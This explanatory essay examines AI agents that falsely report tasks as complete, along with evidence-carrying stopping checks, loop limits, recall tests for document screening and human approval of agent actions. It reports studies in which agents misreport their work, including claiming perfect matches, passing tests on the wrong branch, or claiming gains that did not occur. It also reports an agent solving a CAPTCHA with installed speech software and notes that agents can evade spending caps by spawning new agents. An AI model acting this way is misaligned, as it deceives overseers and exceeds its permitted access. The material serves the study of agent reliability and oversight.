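A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it isn't. Unlike a crash, it gives nobody a reason to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

Advani examined 9,876 recorded τ²-bench runs by eight model families. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 (about 6% of all runs) ended in a false success. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but 3% in telecom. If a retailer's agent failed one job in ten and matched the retail figure, about one job in twenty would end in a false success.

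In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the phone and then object. That may explain the low figure, though telecom is only one setting and differs from the others in other ways too. A customer waiting for a refund can also check, but only days later, when the money fails to arrive.

The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, 75.8% of failures were false successes. That figure isn't comparable with the customer-service rates because it covers older models and only failures in which the agent recorded an assessment of its own work.

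A false report of success can also cause further side effects. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that declared a flight booking complete without checking the confirmation page. The agent then added two real events, marked "confirmed," to the user's calendar.

### Why a second model misses it

The retailer could have another model read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judge models and several prompts. Given a randomly chosen false success and a randomly chosen real one, the best combination of model and prompt rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving that judge the benchmark's full task requirements didn't improve its score.

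Confident language seems to be a large part of the problem. False successes are full of phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed," and judges treated them as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave transcripts with such wording failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than transcripts that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Wording isn't the whole explanation, because hiding the closing message raised one judge's score only from 58% to 64%. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and the judges did no better on their transcripts. They appeared to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

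Advani got better results from a much simpler program, a classifier trained on word patterns in transcripts with known outcomes. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. However, half of the flagged runs were fine, and the classifier's accuracy fell considerably when it moved between airline and retail tasks. That makes it useful for choosing which runs a person should check, but not for accepting work. The judges were also older models, and a leading model of late 2026 might do better.

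### Claims made before any progress

Robot agents can report that a task is finished when they have made no progress on it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, placed models in simulated houses with tasks such as turning on a lamp. Each model saw one camera image per step, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to finish with a report. Across the ten models they analysed most closely, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object.

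Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the model misjudged the scene or used the report to get out of the task. The lack of feedback also makes their test harder than the refund job, where the payment tool returns a result.

Some agents made the reverse mistake. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it never reported success and mostly kept moving until it ran out of steps. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often but correctly reported it far more often. An agent's skill at a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can tell when to stop.

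Newer models still claim to have finished tasks when they haven't. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated robot tasks. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed episodes that way. The images the agents had already received often showed the failure. On 23 of the tasks, the researchers gave a fresh judge only the final images that the agent had received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false. For Codex, the judge was the same model without the history of the run. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

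This judge did well where Advani's did badly, probably because it looked at the result instead of reading an account of it. The percentages count only failures, so they don't show how often the judge would reject good work.

Bai and colleagues also added a software check on each grasp and placement that told the agent when an action had failed. With this check, the agent claimed to have finished the task in 81.2% of failed episodes, down from 87.5%, and the success rate stayed the same. An agent can carry out each action correctly and still not do the task, just as 400 payment calls can succeed without the right 400 customers getting their money.

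The rates depend a great deal on the test. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, again running in Codex, claimed success in only 3 of 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% or 26.8% of its failed attempts, depending on the harness. Agents in this benchmark had to attach a true-or-false success claim to their final call, which may have made failure easier to admit, but the tasks were different too, so this remains a guess. The retailer could easily try it, though, by having the "finish" tool require the agent to state whether the job succeeded and which orders remain.

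### When the agent checks its own work

Another easy measure is to tell the agent to check everything before it finishes. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 difficult command-line tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in a harness called openJuiwen. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent said it had verified every requirement. The harness routinely prompts for such a check, but the prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that the researchers read.

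One task was to design a simple game-console chip whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent had no access to the final test, so it wrote its own model of the console for comparison. It made real repairs, but a small mismatch remained. The agent then compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip, found no differences and reported a perfect match. When the harness prompted it to check again, it spent seven more turns on the same comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In another harness, the same AI model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

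An agent's check often repeats its original mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 engineering programs submitted by agents that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 cases, the program and the calculation the agent used to check it shared an untested assumption or error. A refund agent that counts split shipments as duplicates when it builds the list will do the same when it reviews the list.

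Wider testing by the agent helps less than one might expect. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which has coding agents add features to software in stages, when the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the stage passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Even when the agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion, 45% of the stages failed the hidden tests. These tests addressed each criterion but did not check everything the specification required.

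Tests can also pass while the work is in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the request was tracking, so the person who asked for the change hadn't received it.

### Evidence-carrying termination

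*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which an agent may end a run as complete only if it submits evidence for every required claim and an ordinary program confirms that evidence. For the claim "all refunds issued," it could work as follows.

1. **Requirements.** Before the run, someone other than the agent writes down what a finished job must include. The retailer might require one successful refund of the approved amount for each of the 400 orders on the approved list, all paid during this run, with a total of $20,000.
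2. **Ledger.** While the agent works, software records a receipt for every tool call. The receipt identifies the call and holds the returned value, whether the call succeeded, and which order and date it concerns.
3. **Certificate.** When the agent considers the job done, it submits a list of claims. Each claim gives a value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that connects them, such as "total refunded: $20,000, the sum of these 400 receipts."
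4. **Check.** A program confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required claim is missing. It confirms that each receipt exists, records a success, and concerns the right order and date. It then repeats the calculation. If everything matches, the run may end. Otherwise the agent must continue, and it receives the reasons.

The check uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same records. Suppose the agent makes 400 payment calls and the payment provider declines three of the refunds because the customers have closed their accounts. The agent still writes a confident report, producing the kind of transcript that misleads a judge. The program finds 397 successful receipts and returns the other three order numbers. It would also catch a reply that arrived normally but contained an error message, a receipt from last week's run, or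 a total the agent copied wrongly.

Liu tested the method on 22 invented data tasks, such as looking up values and comparing totals between dates. Each run began from either a finished state or an unfinished one that the agent could still repair, with three attempts at each. The table compares the method with a controller reproduced from existing software and with a language model that read the full record.

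| Stopping method | Ended too early, from an unfinished state | Completed with evidence, from either state | Refused to accept finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 |
| Language model as critic | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 |

The score of 0 is impressive but is partly due to the design, because most of the planted faults were of kinds that the program checks for. On three other types of fault, the method ended too early in 0 of 18 runs, compared with 6 of 18 for the controller.

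The number of completed tasks hardly changed. Both methods accepted all 66 finished jobs. From the unfinished states, the new method reached a supported completion in 31 runs and the controller in 26. In the other 35 runs, the new method left the job openly unfinished. Its main benefit was therefore that it left incomplete work open instead of wrongly declaring it finished, so the retailer would get a list of three unpaid customers rather than three complaints a fortnight later.

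Compared with the controller, each run took 0.9 more decision turns, about 4,650 more tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.3 more seconds, and cost a quarter of a cent more. The added cost is negligible next to a $50 refund, but this figure excludes the labour of writing the requirements and connecting the payment records.

### What the check cannot establish

Liu cautions that an accepted certificate means that the recorded evidence supports the claims under the written requirements, not that the claims are true. If the recording software stores "request received" as "paid," the certificate will pass before any money moves. Someone who can alter the ledger can invent a consistent set of receipts. And if 100 of the 400 orders are split shipments, the program will confirm that the agent paid all 100 of those customers the approved amount.

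Deciding that work should continue can also be risky. Li and colleagues describe a web task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In all three harnesses they compared, the model stopped and asked the user to solve the CAPTCHA. Two of the runs ended there with a score of zero. The third harness twice sent a standard message to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. The benchmark gave that run full marks.

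A refund agent that finds three closed accounts and is told to continue might look for somewhere else to send the money. The harness therefore also needs to let the agent end the run by reporting that a person has to decide. Liu's design allows for this by treating "stuck" as a separate decision with its own rule. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a harness for writing computer-checkable mathematics that ends the run as failed if the model replies three times in a row without calling a tool and the work still hasn't passed its checks. This rule at least prevents an endless exchange, as spending limits also do.

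### Who writes the acceptance criteria

When a program checks whether the refunds are done, whoever wrote the criteria makes the real decision. An engineer who codes "paid" as "the provider accepted the request" has decided what counts as a refund, perhaps without the finance manager knowing there was a choice.

The list of 400 orders is a particular weakness because the agent compiled it. A requirement to refund "every order on the approved list" tests the payments but not the list. To test the list, somebody has to define a duplicate without relying on the agent's matching rule, for example as two charges for a single purchase in the payment provider's records. That definition would exclude a customer who paid once for an order that arrived in two parcels. Writing the definition forces the retailer to decide how to treat split shipments before it issues any refunds.

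A model can also write a useful draft of the criteria, but the draft may include conditions the task doesn't justify. *VerifierBench* (2026) finds this problem in checking programs that models wrote for software tasks. One checker for a fault in Django, a web framework, put an unjustified limit on where a repair could be made. The agent had tested its checker only on repairs in permitted places, so every test gave the result it expected. The finance manager should therefore review the model's draft and try it on a few awkward orders, including a valid refund that the draft might wrongly reject.

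Many tasks have criteria that nobody can write down in full. A program can confirm that each email to a customer has the right name and amount, but not that the apology is tactful. The mathematics harness therefore combines checks. It accepts a new file only if the file exists, compiles and has no parts marked as unfinished, and a language model then judges that it meets the goal. A file can compile and still prove a different theorem from the one requested. Judging this is the hardest part of the review, and it is left to the language model, the least dependable of the checks.

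Completeness is also hard to test. The retailer wants the agent to find every duplicate, but no record lists the ones it missed. A clerk could examine 200 random orders that the agent left off the list. If none is a duplicate, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the remaining orders are. Among 10,000 orders, nearly 150 customers could still be left without a refund. The finance manager has to judge whether that is good enough.

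For such work, the retailer can have a program check whatever can be expressed as a rule and have a person decide whether to accept the rest. The record should list the program's checks separately from the person's decisions, so that nobody takes the fact that 400 emails were sent as evidence that they were good. A person's acceptance doesn't prove that the work is good either, since people also approve defective work.

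People often discover a criterion only when they see the result. After reading ten draft emails, the manager might realise that the emails shouldn't mention an internal fraud check and add that to the requirements. The agent in the console task also changed its criterion after seeing an unwanted result, but it had no authority to redefine the job. The harness should let the agent propose a change to the criteria and keep the run open until the manager accepts the change.

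## Deciding whether to continue

Some work has no natural end. A payment run is over once every approved customer has the money, but a search for more duplicates could go on until the agent has checked every order the retailer ever took. Reading for a literature review and improving a web page can also go on indefinitely. In work like this, someone has to decide when doing more is no longer worthwhile.

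Suppose the refund agent is now searching a new batch of orders. It has found 190 duplicates, and 8,000 orders remain unchecked.

### When another step is worth taking

The basic rule of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that deals with such decisions, is to continue while the expected gain from another step exceeds its cost. If checking an order costs 30 cents and finding a duplicate is worth $60, the retailer should check the next order if it has more than a 0.5% chance of being a duplicate. If the agent checks the most suspicious orders first, that chance falls as it works down the list, and the agent should stop when the chance drops below 0.5%.

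A machine can estimate some of these terms. It can predict the chance of finding a duplicate from the orders already checked, and it can add up model fees and staff time. But the $60 gain is a human judgement, made by someone at the retailer, about how much it matters to return customers' money. Each duplicate the agent finds costs the retailer a $50 refund, so a program instructed only to save money would never start the search. If that person chose $20 instead, the search would end when the chance fell to 1.5%.

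*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies the rule to people reading a ranked list of documents before a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to file a patent. A document is worth reading only if it might change the decision. The paper's software estimates the chance that the next document contains useful evidence, and the user supplies the cost of reading it and the value of right and wrong decisions.

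Suppose a company plans to file for a patent, but there is a 20% chance that an earlier invention would invalidate it. If such an invention exists, filing would leave the company $50,000 worse off than giving up. If the next document has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing the invention, reading it is worth $50 on average. Fletcher and Stevenson's formula gives only $10, because it multiplies the one-in-1,000 chance by the value of knowing the truth for certain, which is $10,000 (20% of $50,000). But the one-in-1,000 chance already reflects the possibility that no earlier invention exists. The formula counts that possibility twice, so using it can end a search too soon.

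Rules based on the formula still did well in a test on patents. In one setting, the simplest of them read 3.4 documents on average and reached the right decision 89% of the time. A rule designed to find a fixed share of the relevant documents read 2,148 and was always right. Given the penalty Fletcher and Stevenson assigned to reading, the extra accuracy was far from worthwhile, since avoiding each wrong decision took nearly 20,000 more documents. At a minute per document, that is about 330 hours, which would be far too long for a minor gadget but possibly worthwhile for a new drug.

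Looking only one step ahead can also end a search too early. One small medical study may not change a decision, even when ten together would. Fletcher and Stevenson tried valuing the next documents as a batch, and on medical reviews this did better than valuing them one at a time in all three settings. When users were willing to act on weak evidence, though, stopping after 100 documents did better than both.

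### Runaway loops

A stopping rule helps only if the software applies it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for loops that can keep calling models or tools because nothing in the software is certain to end them. Their tool analyses a program's code without running it. It flagged 74 loops across 6,549 public agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

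One case was in NVIDIA's published code for a virtual assistant. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on attempts. If the model kept returning nothing, the charges would keep growing, and so would the conversation it had to process. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a similar retry after an error. Another 14 cases were conversations between agents with no cap on turns, where each reply can prompt the next.

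None of the 68 loops had an effective limit, although the popular frameworks offer one. Hou and colleagues explain that developers may leave the limit out, set it badly or attach it to the wrong loop. For example, the retailer might cap each search at ten passes but have a second model review the result and send it back whenever it finds a problem. The count restarts with each new search, so the job can still go on forever.

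The 47 projects are less than 1% of those examined, but the true number is probably higher. The tool finds only loops that are visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that keeps varying its actions without making progress. The researchers also didn't measure how often these loops fail to stop in practice. An ordinary error could trigger one, and so could an attacker, for instance by supplying a document that the agent's software always fails to read.

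### Setting and raising limits

Developers can limit a run's turns, time or spending, and each limit catches different problems.

| Limit | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A long series of quick, cheap steps | A single step that takes hours or costs a fortune |
| Time | A tool that hangs, or a run that would miss its deadline | Rapid spending before the deadline |
| Money | Expensive models and ever-longer conversations | A cheap loop that emails the same customer 500 times |

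Engineers often end up choosing these numbers because the settings are in the code. That makes sense for the number of times to retry a failed connection, but the finance manager should set the spending cap. At 30 cents an order, checking the remaining 8,000 would cost $2,400. If an engineer has capped spending at $1,500, the search will end with 3,000 orders unchecked, without anyone having decided that those customers don't matter.

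Raising a limit is a decision to continue, so it calls for the same authority as setting one. An agent that can raise its own limit effectively has none. An agent can also get around its limit by starting a second agent with a fresh allowance, and a scheduler that automatically restarts failed runs can have the same effect. The retailer should therefore count spending across the whole job rather than separately for each run.

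When a run reaches its limit, the harness could help the manager decide whether to pay for more by saving the work and reporting what the latest spending achieved. An error message alone doesn't help with that decision. Suppose the last 1,000 orders cost $300 to check. If the check found two duplicates, which the manager values at $120 in total, the manager should probably refuse an extension. If it found 12, worth $720, the cap was too low. A warning at 80% of the budget would give the manager time to decide before the run ends.

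### Activity without progress

An agent can stay within its limits and still make no progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing each action and its result with recent ones, and treating a match as a sign that the agent is stuck. It also suggests tracking a measure of progress, such as the number of tests passed, and intervening if the measure doesn't change for a set number of steps. The software can then prompt the agent to try a different approach, or restart it with a summary of what it has learned.

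Repetition is an unreliable sign of trouble, however. A search of 8,000 orders can be working properly even though it consists of nearly identical actions, most of which find nothing. An agent can also make matters worse while doing something new every time.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to attract more sign-ups. After each round, a simulation that the agent could not access calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of the main test, but sign-ups had stayed flat or fallen in 56% of them.

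In one run, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds, mainly by removing steps and writing a clearer headline and button. Over the next three rounds it added touches such as a customer testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. Stopping after the third round would have been best, but nobody could have told this from the agent's reports.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. When the software accepted the agent's claims, sign-ups peaked at 95 on average and ended at 77. When a stronger model read and judged the changes, sign-ups peaked at 100 and ended at 87. When the software kept only changes that raised the measured number, sign-ups reached 113 and stayed there. They could not have fallen, because the software rejected any change that lowered them.

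The stronger model rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups. It could read the pages but could not know how the simulated visitors would respond. On another task, where the goal was to meet five requirements that could be checked in the files, the same model made no such mistakes. Its ability to judge progress therefore depended on whether it could see the evidence. Each arrangement ran only three times, with a single agent, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

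The measured number also had a weakness. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, sign-ups rose, which the simulation counted as an improvement. The judging model flagged that the change would merely add unverified accounts. No measurement can determine whether such an account is worth having, so the site's owner has to decide what counts as progress before the software can track it.

Saving every version and keeping the best one also makes continuing too long less harmful, since the extra rounds waste money but don't undo earlier gains.

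### When to stop reading

If the refund agent goes a long time without finding a duplicate, there may be none left, or it may be looking in the wrong place. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in document screening. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find and hand over documents relevant to the case. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that bears on a question, such as whether a medical test works. In both, software can rank the documents by likely relevance and improve the ranking as people read from the top and judge each one. The ranking saves work only if people stop before reaching the end of the list.

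The usual measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant items that the search has found. If the agent has found 190 duplicates and ten remain, recall is 190 out of 200, or 95%. Recall is difficult to measure in practice because nobody knows how many items remain.

A common rule of thumb is to stop screening after a certain number of irrelevant documents in a row. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) tested this rule on past reviews whose relevant studies they already knew. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row reduced the reading by 41% on average, but in 39% of cases it found less than 95% of the relevant studies.

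A long run of irrelevant documents suggests that relevant ones are rare among those left, but recall also depends on how many documents remain. If 2% of the unchecked orders are duplicates, 400 unchecked orders contain eight duplicates and 8,000 contain 160. With 190 already found, recall would be 96% in the first case and 54% in the second. The run may also be temporary. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated searches often found no relevant documents for a while and then started finding them again, perhaps because the ranking had reached a new cluster.

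Estimating the number of relevant documents from an early sample is also risky. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give the example of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. If a team bases its estimate on a random sample of 1,000 and stops after finding 95% of the estimated number, it will stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate will be so high that the team never reaches its target and reads all 20,000 documents.

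### Testing whether enough has been found

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical test. At some point the reviewers stop following the ranking and read a random sample of the remaining documents. They then calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant ones if they had missed their recall target. If that probability is low enough, they can stop reading.

Suppose the retailer wants to find at least 95% of the duplicates. It has found 190, so it has missed this target if 11 or more remain, because 190 out of 201 is 94.5%. To test this, a clerk checks a random sample of the 8,000 unchecked orders. If 11 duplicates remained, a sample of 1,000, or one order in eight, would miss all of them with a probability of about (7/8)¹¹, or 23%, so finding none would be weak evidence that the target has been met. With a sample of about 1,900 orders, the probability falls to 5%. If the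 clerk then finds no duplicates, the retailer can reject, at the 5% level, the possibility that 11 or more remain.

This means that if the retailer had missed its target, a sample this large would contain no duplicates at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is only a 5% chance that the retailer has missed its target. The result also depends on the clerk recognising a duplicate, which is why the agent shouldn't check the sample itself.

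At 30 seconds per order, the clerk needs about 16 hours to check the sample, compared with 67 for all 8,000 orders. If the clerk finds one duplicate, the sample has to grow to about 2,700 orders. The required sample size also depends on the recall target and the risk the retailer accepts.

| Recall target | Remaining duplicates that would mean a miss | Sample with no duplicates, 5% level | Sample with no duplicates, 1% level |
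|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 or more | About 500 | About 700 |
| 90% | 22 or more | About 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 95% | 11 or more | About 1,900 | About 2,700 |
| 99% | 2 or more | About 6,200 | About 7,200 |

The finance manager has to decide which of these samples is enough, because the statistics can't be used to settle that. At the 5% level, raising the target from 95% to 99% means checking another 4,300 orders, or about 36 hours of work, but the retailer could then rule out two remaining duplicates instead of 11. The test can justify stopping only after the manager has decided whether that is worth the extra work.

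The retailer also can't keep drawing new samples until one contains no duplicates. If it has missed its target and each sample has a 5% chance of passing anyway, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five independent samples will pass. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, criticise a similar practice that is common among reviewers, who take a sample, go back to reading if it contains anything relevant, and sample again later. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method also repeats its test as the sample grows, and they acknowledge that they did not formally correct for this. In their experiments, it missed the target in 3.3% of cases, within the 5% they allowed.

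Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the stopping point in advance. Before the main review, a separate team reads random documents until it has found a set number of relevant ones. The main review stops once it has found enough of these itself. To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, reviewers would have to find 14 of 14 known relevant documents, or 45 of 50.

Starting with more known documents takes more work at first but can save a lot of reading later. For one topic, Lewis and colleagues simulated 100 reviews that started with 14 known documents and 100 that started with 30. The most demanding review that started with 14 took 14 times as much work as the most demanding one that started with 30.

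If the retailer uses customers who have complained about double charges as its known duplicates, its sample won't be random. People are probably more likely to notice an extra $400 charge than an extra $4 one, so the agent could find every customer who complained and still miss many small duplicates.

### How well the rules work

Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections of documents that people had already screened in full. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method never stopped short of its recall target. It was cautious, though: with a 95% target, people who had already reached the target still had to read about a third of the remaining documents, on average. With rules that stop screening after a run of irrelevant documents, people found only about a third of the relevant ones, on average across the settings tested.

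Müller-Hansen is an author of both studies, so an independent comparison would be useful, although the code and simulation data are public. The existing comparison excluded collections with fewer than 1,000 documents and those in which less than 1% were relevant. It also treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct. Such decisions probably contain errors, partly because screeners get tired, according to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews*.

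Stopping after a fixed percentage of the documents works no better. For *When to stop reviewing* (2026), Kempny, Annac and colleagues ran 35,000 simulations with the screening tool ASReview on documents from five reviews. Finding every relevant study would have required reading an average of 3% of the documents in one review and 77% in another. A percentage that was safe for both would mean a great deal of unnecessary reading in the first review and save little work in the second.

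### Who chooses the target

Repke and colleagues report that people often consider a recall of 70% or less good enough in legal cases. Lewis and colleagues point out that a party obliged to hand over 80% of the relevant documents may not want to give its opponent 90%. They also report that courts have penalised parties for missing their stated targets. Systematic reviews need higher recall because missing studies can bias their conclusions.

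Official guidance on when to stop is still unsettled. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that guidelines for systematic reviews did not yet permit using machine learning to reduce how much people read. A seminar notice from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine mentions a possible update on stopping criteria in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes medical reviews. In a joint position on AI (Flemyng, 2025), Cochrane and three similar organisations state that authors remain ultimately responsible for their reviews. If authors accept the software's recommendation to stop, they are still responsible for the studies they miss.

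Readers can't always tell how a review's authors made that decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025) examined 2,271 published reviews and listed stopping rules among the important details that authors leave out.

Another limitation of recall is that it counts every item equally. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) notes that large, high-quality studies often dominate the evidence, while small ones may add little. If the refund agent finds 190 duplicates of $5 each and misses one of $5,000, its recall is 99.5%, but it has found less than a fifth of the money. The manager could have the agent check every large order before anyone samples the rest.

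*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends that reviewers decide before they start how much error they can tolerate, and write it into their plan. That makes it harder to lower the target later to match what they have achieved. If the clerk has checked 1,000 orders and found no duplicates, the manager may be tempted to stop and accept 90% recall. That level may well be good enough, but the manager should decide that before the clerk begins.

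## How well people judge when asked to approve

The earlier examples of approval gates used invented catch rates, such as 90% for an alert reviewer and 15% for a poor one. Experiments now give a rough idea of the real rate, and in at least one large test it was close to 15%.

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. The finance manager makes an error of omission by failing to check for split shipments when the agent flags none, and an error of commission by approving a refund because the agent wrongly labelled the order a duplicate.

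### Why people over-rely on automation

The simplest explanation is that relying on the machine saves effort. Approving a refund takes one click, while checking it may mean opening two orders and a delivery record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a literature-review tool that makes the user approve each stage. On a 5-point scale, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5, and people who expected to save more time tended to give higher ratings. However, they had used the tool for only about 15 minutes, and the ratings don't measure whether they skipped checks.

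People also learn to trust a system that keeps being right. If the first 200 refunds the manager checks are all correct, the manager can reasonably expect the next one to be correct too. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, says people become less likely to question automation once they perceive it as about 70% reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

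Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make the agent more dangerous. Suppose the agent's wrong refunds fall from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the manager's catch rate falls from 80% to 20%. The number of wrong refunds that get through still drops, from 2 in 1,000 to 0.8. But the manager now stops only 0.2 in 1,000, down from 8, so the retailer depends almost entirely on the agent to avoid wrong refunds.

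A third explanation is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. On this account, a manager who approves an agent's refunds while preparing the payroll may check them too little because the payroll takes up their attention, even if they have no particular faith in the agent.

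Over a longer period, people can lose the skill they need to judge the work. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes as an arbitrary collection of tasks. Often the operator mainly monitors the process and has to take over when it fails, but gets little practice at running it. Similarly, someone who has only ever approved the agent's lists may not recognise a split shipment that a clerk who has processed refunds for years would.

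Finally, when people share responsibility for a check, it can go undone because the clerk assumes that the manager will check the list and the manager assumes that the clerk already has. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of a medical trial, lists this diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias, along with overconfidence in technology and the habit of leaving mental work to a machine. The trial measured how much wrong advice affected doctors' diagnoses, but could not separate these causes.

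### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how people handle an agent's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to code with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

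Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, software that approves or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published counts, the two sets of decisions overlapped like this:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

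If either the tester or the software had been able to block a command, together they would have caught 943, six more than the software alone. The testers caught almost nothing that the software missed, although people and software often make different mistakes, which is the usual argument for having both.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

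At a catch rate of 13.6%, the earlier reviews of suppliers' bank details would save $1.36 per update and cost about $2.30. The retailer shouldn't assume that its own reviewers would have the same catch rate, though. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people may also take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

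Anthropic sells the product, and it published the experiment while announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default. Its account gives the share of dangerous commands that people and the automated reviewer each caught, but not how many safe ones each blocked. By that measure, a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so a company would need some evidence to assume that its own staff catch 90%.

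### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through reflexively, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they do, because it also depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a person who approves everything without reading approves 100%. In the experiment, the researchers could tell good reviewers from bad ones because they knew which command was dangerous.

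Requests that deserve a refusal are probably uncommon. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Someone who refused all of those and approved the rest would have an approval rate above 99%.

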